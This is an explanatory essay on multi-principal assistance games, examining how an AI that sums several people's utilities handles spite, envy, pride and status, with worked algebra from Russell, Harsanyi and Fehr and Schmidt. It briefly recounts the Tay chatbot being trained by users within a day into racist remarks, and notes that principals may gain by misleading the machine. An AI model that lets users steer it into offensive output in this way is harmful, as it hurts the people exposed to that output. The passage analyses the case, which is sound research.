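# Spite, envy and status-seeking among the people an AI assistant serves: other-regarding utilities in multi-principal assistance games

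## How one machine can serve several people with different wishes

A multi-principal assistance game is a mathematical model of one machine that acts on behalf of several people, called its principals. The machine starts out unsure what each of them wants and learns it by watching what they do. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in two papers in 2020, extending an earlier model with a single principal. The multi-principal model is part of AI research on building systems that serve human preferences. It borrows heavily from welfare economics and voting theory, which have studied how to combine many people's wishes for much longer.

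People's wishes often concern other people. A parent wants a child to do well, a jealous colleague wants a rival to fail, and someone who cares about status wants a higher income than the neighbours, whether their own rises or the neighbours' falls. Each of them has an other-regarding utility, which is a measure of everything a person cares about that depends on other people's outcomes as well as their own. Spite is the preference that someone else be worse off, even at no gain to oneself. A machine with several principals will have to handle such wishes, but the two founding papers do not analyse them, so the model's implications for spite or status have to be worked out from its definitions.

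### One person and one machine

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the one-person version, now usually called an assistance game. In each round, a human and a robot see the current state of a shared world, each choose an action, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. θ is drawn at random before play begins. The human sees it, but the robot has only a prior probability distribution over it and treats the human's actions as evidence.

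The robot's objective is always the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has every reason to teach honestly. A false impression that leads the robot to a worse choice lowers the human's reward as much as the robot's, and there is no third party at whose expense the human could gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employee has their own desires and the employer must design incentives around them. The robot has no such desires and lacks only information, which the human is glad to supply.

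A human who teaches a robot honestly can still act in ways that look odd. In an example from the same paper, the two make office supplies, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. Suppose also that the robot starts with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes the human acts as if alone. If the human makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below one half, so its average estimate becomes one quarter and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.90. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial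 AI*, give the totals as 51.00 for one of each and 46.92 for two staples. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.10 in the second.

Once both players allow for this, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. Robots that learned from demonstrations chosen to teach later earned more reward than robots that learned from demonstrations chosen only to score well. The result concerns incentives, and it assumes that each player knows how the other will interpret its actions. Real people and robots would have to work that out.

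Research on the one-person game continues. Earlier studies mostly used ten or fewer possible reward parameters, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round. In both papers, the person and the assistant still share the same reward, so the person has a reason to be honest.

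### Several people and one machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested, in a remark on related work, a version in which the robot maximises collective utility for a group of humans with competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, took this up in July 2020. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper with the same main title, followed in December. Both use the name for any game in which a robot assists several humans whose payoffs may differ. Their formal definitions cover narrower cases, chiefly one in which the people first demonstrate what they like and the machine then acts. In the December version this game has the following parts:

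- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A;
- the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a fixed number of steps;
- private reward functions R_1 to R_N, one for each person, which attach a number to every pair of state and action (in the July version, to every state);
- a demonstration from each person, meaning a sequence of states and actions that the machine observes;
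- a social welfare function W, which turns the N payoffs into one number.

The machine has to produce its own sequence, τ, to maximize W(R_1(τ), …, R_N(τ)) without ever seeing the reward functions.

Both papers give the same two examples of W. The utilitarian rule adds up the payoffs. The egalitarian rule takes the lowest payoff, so the machine maximises the payoff of whoever is worst off. If one outcome gives two people payoffs of 10 and 1 and another gives them 5 each, the utilitarian rule favours the first, by 11 to 10, and the egalitarian rule favours the second, by 5 to 1. Choosing W is a moral decision that somebody has to make before the machine starts learning, and watching people cannot settle it. Fickinger and colleagues use the sum for the rest of the December paper.

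With one person, W is R_1, so the person and the machine pursue the same thing. With two or more, the machine pursues W while each person i still pursues R_i, and these coincide only in special cases, such as when everyone ranks all the outcomes alike. Outside those cases, the game is no longer fully cooperative, in the papers' phrase. A person who prefers some other outcome to the one that is best overall may gain by misleading the machine. The economists' problem of divergent interests, which is absent from the one-person game, therefore returns as a conflict between the people.

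Even if everyone is honest, the machine has a difficulty that it did not have with one person. A footnote in the December paper describes two people and three options, here called A, B and C, with payoffs (0.6, 0.4, 0) for the first person and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for the second. The first person likes A best and the second likes C best, but B has the highest total, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for each of the others. If each person demonstrates by choosing what they like best, the machine will never see anyone choose B.

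The machine could not safely learn to compromise by picking the middle option, because the same demonstrations fit quite different payoffs. The second and third rows below are further cases constructed for comparison. In all three rows, the first person honestly chooses A and the second honestly chooses C.

| Payoffs of the first and the second person | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
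| (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A machine that has data only on people's favourites cannot tell these rows apart, even though B is the best option in the first row and the worst in the other two. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this for a machine that watches for a while and then commits to one option, and people who always pick their favourite. The machine loses nothing when it serves one person, but when it serves several, its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds for some payoffs. In the first row, a machine that settles on A or C falls short by 0.2 in every round it plays.

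Their remedy is to reward people only when they choose an option they have not chosen before, so that they work down their lists and reveal a full ranking instead of just a favourite. For M options, the ratio between the best possible total and the total the machine achieves then grows, in the worst case, no faster than the square root of M log M. This is an improvement, but a ranking is still incomplete information. The first and third rows of the table contain identical rankings (A, B, C for one person and C, B, A for the other) but require opposite decisions. To maximise a sum, the machine must know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, on a scale that allows comparison between people. The July paper gets this scale by assuming that each person's payoffs over all the options add up to 1.

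### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add payoffs up at all? The usual answer in this literature is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, states it with three axioms:

1. *Individual rationality.* Each person's preferences satisfy the standard postulates of rational choice under risk. Roughly, the person can rank all prospects consistently, lotteries included, and so behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function U_j.
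2. *Rationality of the social ranking.* The ranking of prospects from the moral point of view satisfies the same postulates.
3. *Pareto.* If at least one person prefers prospect X to prospect Y, and nobody has the opposite preference, then X ranks above Y socially.

These three axioms imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, W = a_1U_1 + … + a_NU_N, with every weight positive. A fourth axiom, which requires the ranking to treat all individuals symmetrically, makes the weights equal.

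Geometrically, each prospect is a point whose coordinates are the utilities it gives each person. An even lottery between two prospects lies halfway between their points because expected utilities average (axiom 1), and its social value is likewise halfway between the prospects' social values (axiom 2). If we also assume that two prospects rank as socially equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them, a condition that some statements of the theorem list separately, then social value depends only on the coordinates. A function of the coordinates that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the Pareto axiom makes the weights positive.

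The theorem only partly settles the choice among the three options. A coin toss between A and C gives each person an expected 0.3, while B gives each of them 0.4. Both prefer B to the toss, so by the Pareto axiom the machine must too. The axiom does not rank B against A, because the two people disagree about that. With weights a_1 and a_2, option B beats both A and C only if each weight is less than twice the other. Someone who thinks the first person's interests count three times as much can choose A and still satisfy all three axioms. The symmetry axiom rules this out, but it means little unless the utilities are comparable between people. Harsanyi thought we constantly make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place with that person's tastes, and that we cannot avoid making them even where we do it badly.

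The worst-off rule, by contrast, conflicts with axiom 2, which rules out ranking a coin toss between two equally good options above the options themselves. Options A and C each leave somebody with nothing, so the rule ranks them equal. But if the machine applies the rule to expected payoffs, a coin toss between them scores 0.3 and ranks above both. Defenders of the rule can reply that this counts against axiom 2, since a toss at least gives each person a chance of getting something.

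One background assumption is that the principals agree about the facts. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) showed that when principals start from different beliefs, a machine whose policy cannot be changed to everyone's benefit must shift weight over time towards the people whose beliefs better predict what it observes. An earlier version, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), gives a simple example. Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will turn out red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Both would rather have the robot give the whole cake to whoever is right, which each expects to be worth 27, than split it for a certain 20. No fixed pair of weights produces that policy.

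*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models, also cites Harsanyi's theorem as grounds for learning a reward function that adds up users' utilities. The theorem's axioms do not restrict what those utilities include, so U_j represents whatever person j prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that the theorem applies most intuitively to "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, but the axioms do not require this restriction. Harsanyi himself wrote that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, since people also give weight to the interests of family and friends. In the same essay, he argued separately for excluding antisocial preferences, which the axioms do not rule out.

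### What the definitions leave open

In the multi-principal game, too, R_i can be any function of states and actions. If the state records how each person is faring, R_1 can rise with the first person's income and fall with the second's without any change to the definition. A somewhat harder case is a person who cares how satisfied someone else is, regardless of what that other person owns. R_1 then depends on R_2. The definition still covers this case because R_2 is itself a function of the state, but the machine can no longer study the two people separately, because the second person's tastes affect what would please or annoy the first. This follows from the definitions but appears in neither 2020 paper.

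Both papers use the phrase "selfish agents" for people who each maximise their own R_i while the machine maximises the aggregate. This does not rule out other-regarding preferences, since someone whose R_i consisted entirely of concern for others would also be selfish in this sense. Harsanyi makes the related point that altruists can come into conflict as easily as egoists if their altruistic goals differ.

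None of the papers' examples involves spite. In the July experiment, two people move around a small grid and differ over how much they value three features of its squares. The December paper comes closest to hostility when it discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users trained within a day to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues treat this as a conflict between users who wanted offensive entertainment and everyone else, and they focus on how the pranksters' extreme inputs pulled the system their way. They do not consider whether any of the pranksters wanted other people to suffer. In the three-option example, the first person's payoff of 0 for option C may mean that C does nothing for that person, or that the person would like C well enough if it did not also delight the second. The sum is the same in either case. In a separate set of slides, Russell, a co-author of both papers,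 proposes giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy.

Later work does not seem to have filled the gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* complains that alignment research often assumes "asocial" preferences, and points to recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility gives weight to another's, as a partial remedy. No multi-principal assistance game from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adopted them for spite or status. The nearest papers complicate the setting in other ways:

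- Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, carry the multi-principal problem over to language models. Their agent maximises a weighted sum of users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and access to private information. In tests of 26 models, leading systems often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' objectives conflicted. The conflicts are those of an office, such as a chief executive who halts a project that an engineer wants to continue, and each user's utility covers task success, privacy and preference satisfaction.
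- *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) has an AI agent maximise the sum of several principals' payoffs when some of them discount the future more steeply than others.
- Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a planner that maximises a weighted sum of utilities subject to limits on harm to any individual. Some of their data are preferences about other people's fortunes, for instance about who should receive a donated kidney. The model treats each person's preferences as a single quantity, however, and does not separate a stake in one's own life from an opinion about someone else's. Their "public spirit" condition, which trades personal loss against public gain, is a constraint that the designer imposes on the outcome.

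Work in a neighbouring field makes the separation missing from these models. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents who weigh their own welfare against that of others, and try to infer both the private rewards and the weights from behaviour. They report that this works reliably if one can observe the agents in different groups, presumably because a person's private tastes stay the same when the group changes. They do not address how one machine should then act on behalf of all the agents.

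## Care, spite, envy and pride written as utilities

The separation that Villin and Dimitrakakis make, between a person's own welfare and the weight they give to other people's, is also the basis of a simple model of care and spite. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, sets it out for two people, Alice and Bob, and a robot that serves them both. Each has an intrinsic well-being, w, which covers qualities of their own life such as shelter, warmth, food and safety. These are good for a person whatever other people's lives are like. Their overall utilities are then

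U_A = w_A + c_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + c_BA w_A

The caring coefficient c_AB, which Russell calls a caring factor, is the weight on Bob's well-being in Alice's overall utility, U_A. It need not equal c_BA, since Bob may adore Alice while she dislikes him. In a multi-principal assistance game, U_A and Bob's overall utility, U_B, would replace the private rewards R_1 and R_2.

### One coefficient for care and spite

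If c_AB is positive, Alice is "nice" in Russell's terms and will give up some of her own well-being to help Bob. With a coefficient of 0.5, she would give up one unit to bring him three, but not to bring him one and a half. If the coefficient is zero, she is completely selfish. She would take everything Bob has if she could get away with it, though his poverty in itself would give her no pleasure. If the coefficient is negative, she is "nasty". With −0.5, she would give up one unit to make Bob lose three, and she would be glad to hear of his losses even when they brought her nothing. Russell calls this negative altruism, which is the same thing as spite. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017), a study of two-player games, uses the same signed weight and calls positive values partial altruism and negative values partial spite.

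Some people pay to harm others. Edge's essay *Antisocial Preferences* describes the Joy of Destruction game, in which two players each receive $10 and may pay $1 to burn $5 of their partner's money. If dollars stand in for well-being, Alice gains by burning when her coefficient c is below −0.2. In a study of herders in southern Namibia, Sebastian Prediger and colleagues found that 40 per cent of those from poor rangeland burned their partner's money, compared with about 23 per cent of those from better land. If these choices reflect spite, its strength seems to vary with circumstances, so a machine could not safely treat c as a fixed trait.

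Russell acknowledges considerable dispute about whether preferences split cleanly into a part about oneself and a part about others, and sets it aside. Some economists hold that donors give for the "warm glow" of giving. If that is why Alice gives, the pleasure belongs in w_A, and what looks like care for Bob is a preference about herself. Envy raises a similar problem. Alice's annoyance at Bob's success is outside w_A by definition, but if it keeps her awake, the lost sleep counts in w_A. Her own well-being then depends on Bob's, and no single number c captures the whole connection.

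### Envy and pride

An envious person is unhappy about being behind someone else, and a proud person is happy about being ahead. In an endnote, Russell gives Alice a coefficient for each, E and P, and applies both to the difference in well-being:

U_A = w_A + c w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

= (1 + E + P) w_A + (c − E − P) w_B

Suppose Alice cares about Bob a little (c = 0.2) but is also envious (E = 0.5) and proud (P = 0.3). Her utility is 1.8w_A − 0.6w_B, so she gains when Bob is worse off. This is why Russell writes that pride and envy work roughly like sadism. Care offsets them, but Alice's attitude to Bob turns hostile once E + P exceeds c.

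The word "roughly" is needed because envy and pride also raise the weight Alice puts on herself, here from 1 to 1.8. Her own gains please her both directly and by improving her position relative to Bob. Her choices don't reveal this increase, because multiplying a utility by a positive number doesn't change any choice. She behaves exactly like someone with no envy or pride and a caring coefficient of −0.6/1.8, or −1/3. The increase matters only when a machine adds her utility to Bob's.

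Russell does not take the algebra this far, but the ratio (c − E − P)/(1 + E + P) stays above −1 however large E and P become, provided c is above −1. Someone who cares only about the gap will therefore never accept a loss bigger than the one it inflicts, since that would worsen their position relative to the other person. A purely spiteful person with a coefficient of −3 would give up two units to make Bob lose one.

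Russell calls the formula "somewhat oversimplified", and it is oversimplified in at least two ways. First, people mostly compare what they can see, such as status and possessions. Alice sees Bob's new car but not the overtime that paid for it, so each may wear themselves out trying to match the other. Second, E and P appear only as a sum, so the formula cannot represent someone who hates being behind but takes no pleasure in being ahead. When Alice is ahead, the gap w_B − w_A is negative, so her envy term raises her utility.

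The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, avoid the second problem by giving the two situations separate coefficients. For two people with money payoffs x_i and x_j, person i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Each "max" term is zero unless the gap runs in its direction, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The coefficient α measures the discomfort of being behind, and β the discomfort of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. They rely on an earlier study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which subjects ranked divisions of money between themselves and another person. They strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and many also disliked earning more, though less strongly.

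Multiplying out the formula and comparing it with Russell's shows that the same person can be spiteful towards someone who has more and kind to someone who has less. A person who is behind has the utility (1 + α)x_i − αx_j, and so acts like a spiteful person with a caring coefficient of −α/(1 + α). Once ahead, that person has the utility (1 − β)x_i + βx_j, and so acts like someone who cares, with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). With α = 4, a person who is behind would pay a dollar to take $1.25 from the other, which is the price Fehr and Schmidt give. With β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over.

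A negative β would represent pride. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people like being ahead, but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments in question. That is a good reason when the aim is to predict how a group will behave, but a machine that serves particular people must still deal with a proud principal's utility.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and real responders often reject low offers. These rejections fit envy and spite equally well. An envious responder with α = 4 rejects any offer below four ninths of the sum, and so does a spiteful responder with Russell's utility and a coefficient of −0.8. More generally, *The pursuit of happiness* (2025)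 finds that in a simplified version of the game, any negative coefficient is enough to make a responder reject an offer close to zero.

In the money-burning game, the players start level, so burning $5 of Bob's money puts Alice ahead, with $9 to his $5, and her dislike of being behind (α) doesn't affect her choice. She prefers to burn only if she is spiteful (c below −0.2) or likes being ahead (β below −0.25). But if she expects Bob to burn her money, she would end up with $5 to his $9 by holding back, or $4 each by burning his too, and an α above 0.25 is enough to make her burn. Some of the burning in such experiments may therefore come from people who would not have burned a trusted partner's money.

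### Rank

A person may also care about their rank, regardless of the size of the gaps. The simplest version adds a fixed amount, r, to Alice's utility for each person below her. If Alice has 20 units and two others have 30 and 10, her utility does not change if the lowest rises to 19, but it falls by r if the lowest reaches 21.

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that people value partly because they are scarce or better than someone else's. Russell's examples include a house, an Olympic medal, an education and an accent. Russell points out that places are limited, so nobody can move up without someone else moving down. This makes the contest for position zero-sum, although the pleasure people get from it need not be, since some care about their place much more than others do.

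Concern for rank can lead people to turn down a gain. The Edge essay cites research by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues on "last-place aversion", in which people near the bottom of the income distribution oppose redistribution because they fear that those below will catch up or overtake them. Suppose a programme would raise one person from 12 to 13 and a poorer neighbour from 10 to 14. The first person gains a unit but loses a place, and will oppose the programme if r is greater than 1.

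The table compares the four forms by the most Alice would give up to make Bob lose one unit. The coefficients are chosen so that this amount is the same for the first three forms when she is behind.

| Alice's utility | While she is behind Bob | While she is ahead of Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Spite, c = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Envy and pride, E + P = 1 and c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fehr and Schmidt, α = 1 and β = 0.25 | 0.5 | Nothing; she would give up a third of a unit to bring him one |
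| Rank, with weight r | r if it takes her past him, otherwise nothing | Nothing, unless he is about to pass her |

### Caring about someone's overall utility

In all these formulas, Alice responds to how Bob's own life is going. Someone who loves Bob might care about everything that matters to him, including his feelings about her. Her utility then depends on his overall utility, and his may depend on hers:

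U_A = w_A + a U_B

U_B = w_B + b U_A

Russell decides against this version because it is circular. He adds that solutions sometimes exist, but that one can question the underlying model. Simon, Saari and Keller prefer this version in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (2020). They argue that if two people who are fond of each other go out to dinner, each should be able to value everything that makes the other happy, not just the other's enjoyment of the food. Critics object that this counts the same pleasure twice, since Bob's enjoyment pleases Alice, which pleases Bob, and so on without end. Simon and colleagues reply that the two equations can be solved together without following the loop.

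To solve them, substitute the second equation into the first. This gives U_A = w_A + a w_B + ab U_A, and therefore

U_A = (w_A + a w_B) / (1 − ab)

U_B = (w_B + b w_A) / (1 − ab)

The factor 1/(1 − ab) is the sum of all the echoes, 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which converges only if ab lies between −1 and 1. When ab equals 1, the solution is undefined. For example, if a and b both equal 1, the two equations can hold only if w_A + w_B is zero.

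Beyond that point a solution exists again, but it makes no sense. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss an example from the economist David Pearce in which a and b are both 2. Alice's utility comes out as −(w_A + 2w_B)/3, so two people who adore each other are both worse off whenever either one's life improves. No process of adjustment would reach this solution. If Alice lost one unit, Bob's utility would fall by two, hers would fall by another four, and the decline would never stop.

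Intense hatred causes the same trouble. Ray and Vohra describe two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, who each enjoy their own whiskey and put a weight of −2 on the other's utility. Solving for their utilities gives each man a weight of −1/3 on his own drinking, so each would be better off sober. In Russell's model, a coefficient of −2 gives U = w_own − 2w_other, which makes sense. Each man wants to drink and wants the other to go without, and if they must either both drink or both abstain, they would rather abstain. Russell's version can therefore represent hatred of any strength, which is useful for a machine that may have to serve bitter enemies.

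For any number of people, the coefficients form a matrix A with zeros on its diagonal. The equations become U = w + AU, and the solution is U = (I − A)^(-1) w, where I is the identity matrix. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of matrices whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest to study when such a system gives each person a single, well-defined utility. A simple sufficient condition is that the absolute values of each person's coefficients add up to less than 1. Larger groups reach this limit at smaller individual weights. Two friends who each put a weight of 0.4 on the other's utility meet the condition, but if four friends each put that weight on each of the others, every person's weights add up to 1.2 and the feedback among their utilities grows without bound.

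With only two people and ab below 1, the solution is Russell's formula with both utilities multiplied by the same positive number. Alice, Bob and a machine that adds up their utilities would therefore each make the same choices under either version.

A third person changes this. Suppose Alice puts a weight of 0.5 on Bob's utility, Bob puts −0.4 on Carol's, and Alice puts none on Carol's. The solution is U_A = w_A + 0.5w_B − 0.2w_C, so Alice has taken on part of Bob's grudge. If she instead put a weight of −0.5 on Bob's utility, her weight on Carol's well-being would be +0.2, because Carol's gains lower Bob's utility. If she cared only about Bob's well-being, and not his utility, Carol would not enter her utility. Simon and colleagues also note that one person's utility can affect another's even when the two never interact directly.

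### Hard cases

Greedy people can harm others without wanting to. A factory owner who pollutes a river to save money may hurt people downstream more than a spiteful neighbour would, but the owner's coefficient towards them can be zero. Such an owner would let someone else treat the waste for free, whereas a spiteful owner would refuse. People can also harm those they care about. A sister with a coefficient of 0.5 towards her brother will still contest a will if every unit she wins takes one from him, because her gain outweighs half of his loss. Russell also distinguishes spite from ordinary greed, in which Alice shrinks Bob's share only to enlarge her own.

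Wanting a wrongdoer punished looks like spite, because Alice may give something up to see Bob suffer and gain nothing by it. Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, stress that people repay friendly and hostile acts even when they can expect no material benefit. Retribution differs from spite in its cause. Alice would have wished Bob well if he had behaved, and she may do so again once he has served his sentence. Her coefficient must therefore depend on what Bob did and, on some accounts, also on why he did it. In a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Fehr and Schmidt summarise, people judge an action by whether the intention behind it was kind or hostile.

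The sources disagree about whether to count retribution as hostile. The Edge essay groups the punishment of people who break social norms with prosocial behaviour. Russell treats revenge as a form of malice, though he concedes that it helps to keep members of a community in line. He proposes to replace it with a policy that weighs the harm to the offender against the benefits of deterrence and prevention. That policy would satisfy someone who wants less crime and might have nothing against the offender, but not someone who thinks the offender deserves to suffer even if nobody else ever learns of it. Anyone writing a rule that gave hostile preferences no weight would have to decide whether the second person's wish counts as hostile.

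Suppose Alice is disgusted by a harmless private habit of her neighbour Bob. She objects to the habit itself, so her utility needs a term separate from her caring coefficient, such as −m whenever he indulges. That coefficient can still be positive, and she would be content if he found another habit he enjoyed just as much, whereas a spiteful neighbour would mind the new one too. Simon and colleagues call preferences about another person's outcomes "paternalistic" when they ignore what that person wants.

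A theorem by Ray and Vohra shows a formal difference between hatred and meddling. Suppose each person's utility depends only on their own action and other people's utilities, and the system is free of the breakdowns described above. Then whenever nobody can gain by changing their own action alone, no other outcome would be better for some people and worse for none. This holds even if everybody hates everybody else, but it can fail when people meddle, in the sense of caring directly about what others do. If Alice and Bob each gain 1 from their own private habit and lose 2 from the other's, both will indulge and end up at −1, though both would get 0 if they abstained.

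If Alice wants to win a race against Bob, she can get her wish only if he loses. This is a preference about rank, and it need not include any wish for Bob to be unhappy. But a preference for rank alone gives her no reason to run faster rather than trip him, since either would put her in front. If she would refuse to trip him, her utility must also include something else, such as care for Bob or a wish to win fairly. If she is certain to win and still hopes he will twist his ankle, that is spite.

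Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who visited a region of Bangladesh soon after a major flood. Sachs offered sympathy to a farmer who had lost his house, fields, livestock and a child. The farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his "damned neighbor" had lost his wife and all his children too. Russell tells the story to show the power of envy and pride, but several of the utilities above would explain the farmer's reply.

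Suppose both men started at 10, and the flood left the farmer at 4 and the neighbour at 1. A spiteful farmer would be happier than before the flood if his coefficient was below −2/3, since the neighbour's loss of 9 would then outweigh his own loss of 6. A farmer who cared about the gap would be happier only if E + P was greater than 2, because he lost 6 and moved only 3 ahead. One who cared about rank would have to value being above his neighbour at more than the 6 he lost. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain the remark with these numbers, because the men started level and its β is never negative. The word "damned" suggests an old quarrel, so the farmer may have felt that his neighbour deserved the loss. He may also have been hiding his grief from a stranger.

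## What adding up utilities does with spite and status

Suppose the machine adds up people's overall utilities, as Russell defines them, the way Fickinger and colleagues have it add up private rewards. Most of what follows is derived from the model's definitions and is not a published result.

### The weight on each person's well-being

For Alice and Bob, the sum is

U_A + U_B = (w_A + c_AB w_B) + (w_B + c_BA w_A)

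= (1 + c_BA) w_A + (1 + c_AB) w_B

The weight on Alice's well-being is 1 plus Bob's caring coefficient towards her. With more people, collecting the terms in the same way gives person j's well-being a weight of

1 + the sum of everyone else's caring coefficients towards j

The machine therefore does more for people whom others like and less for those whom others dislike. A person's feelings about others don't change that person's own weight, but spite lowers other people's weights, so a spiteful person can still end up with more.

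Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019) present one version of this formula in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, for groups that must agree on a single option, such as a family choosing a restaurant. They show that a person's weight is the sum of the weights that everyone in the group, including that person, puts on the person's satisfaction. In their example, four people choose among three options. The first option wins if the machine counts only their own tastes, the second if it also counts their care for one another's tastes, and the third if they care about one another's overall utility. Salehi-Abari and colleagues allow no negative weights and acknowledge that this excludes groups with spiteful or envious members. The algebra holds without that restriction when people respond to each other's well-being.

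If people respond to each other's overall utility, ill will also spreads through friendships. In the earlier example, Alice put a weight of 0.5 on Bob's utility and Bob put −0.4 on Carol's. Bob's grudge alone would lower Carol's weight from 1 to 0.6, but Alice takes on half of it, which lowers Carol's weight to 0.4. The more other people care about the person holding a grudge, the more weight its target loses.

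Legal philosophers have argued about whether a sum should work like this. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes Ronald Dworkin's complaint that people's chances come to depend on the "respect or affection" that others have for them, which he called a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving such preferences out would undercount the people who hold them. The formula counts each person's overall utility exactly once, which supports Hart, but it counts each person's well-being once for that person and again for everyone who has feelings about it, which is what Dworkin objected to. They disagree about which of these quantities people are entitled to have counted equally, a question that algebra can't settle.

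### Dividing ten units

Suppose the machine has ten units of something useful to divide between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their share. Each extra unit then matters less than the one before, so that going from 4 units to 8 is worth no more than going from 1 to 2. If the weights are a for Alice and b for Bob, and Alice gets x units, the machine maximises

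a ln x + b ln(10 − x)

At the best split, giving a little more to either person would add the same amount to the total, so a/x = b/(10 − x). The shares are therefore proportional to the weights.

If Alice and Bob are indifferent to each other, each gets 5. If Bob cares about Alice with a coefficient of 0.5 and she is indifferent to him, her weight is 1.5 and his is 1, so she gets 6 and he gets 4. If he is spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.5, her weight is 0.5 and his is 1, so she gets 3.33 and he gets 6.67. Alice's wishes are the same in all three cases, but compared with being indifferent, Bob gets 1 unit less when he cares about her and 1.67 more when he is spiteful.

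Adding up utilities restrains Bob somewhat. A spiteful Bob who made the division himself would keep all ten units, but the machine gives him all ten only when his coefficient reaches −1 and Alice's weight falls to zero. Below −1 her weight is negative, so the total rises when she loses something, even if nobody else receives it.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers the objection that it is unfair for Bob to get less just because he is nicer. He replies that Bob would be content with the outcome, because this model has no term for resentment. Bob may even be happier overall than Alice, since he enjoys her well-being as well as his own. Russell adds that Bob would resist any transfer of resources from Alice to himself, and suggests imagining that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

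That last claim fails in the ten-unit example. If kind Bob made the division himself, he would keep 6.67 units and give Alice 3.33. His overall utility is 2.41 at an equal split and only 2.28 when she has 6 and he has 4. In general, moving a small amount from Alice to Bob at the machine's best split leaves total utility unchanged. Alice cares only about herself, so she loses and Bob must gain. He would resist such a transfer only in extreme cases, such as when the machine has given Alice everything and he would have done the same. That may be true of a newborn's parent, but not of someone with a coefficient of 0.5.

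Part of Russell's reply still holds. Bob's own well-being falls by 0.22 when he goes from 5 units to 4, but he gets 0.09 of that back through his pleasure in Alice's gain. When Bob is spiteful instead, his spite cuts Alice's share from 5 units to 3.33, and she gets no such compensation because she cares only about her own share. If she were fond of him, with a coefficient of 0.5, his weight would rise to 1.5 and her share would fall further, to 2.5 units.

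In an assistance game, the machine must also learn how Bob feels about Alice. The coefficient enters the sum as a multiplier, so only the machine's average estimate of it matters. If the machine assigns equal probability to coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, the average is zero and it divides the units equally. If Bob is in fact spiteful, Alice receives less as the machine learns this, and she gets 4.29 units once it is three-quarters sure.

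A sum of utilities doesn't show why someone's utility is high. Chang retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen that compares two outcomes. In one, the government redistributes money from a richer person to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If the utilities are the same in both outcomes, a machine that ranks outcomes only by utilities must rank them equal.

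### Many mild dislikes

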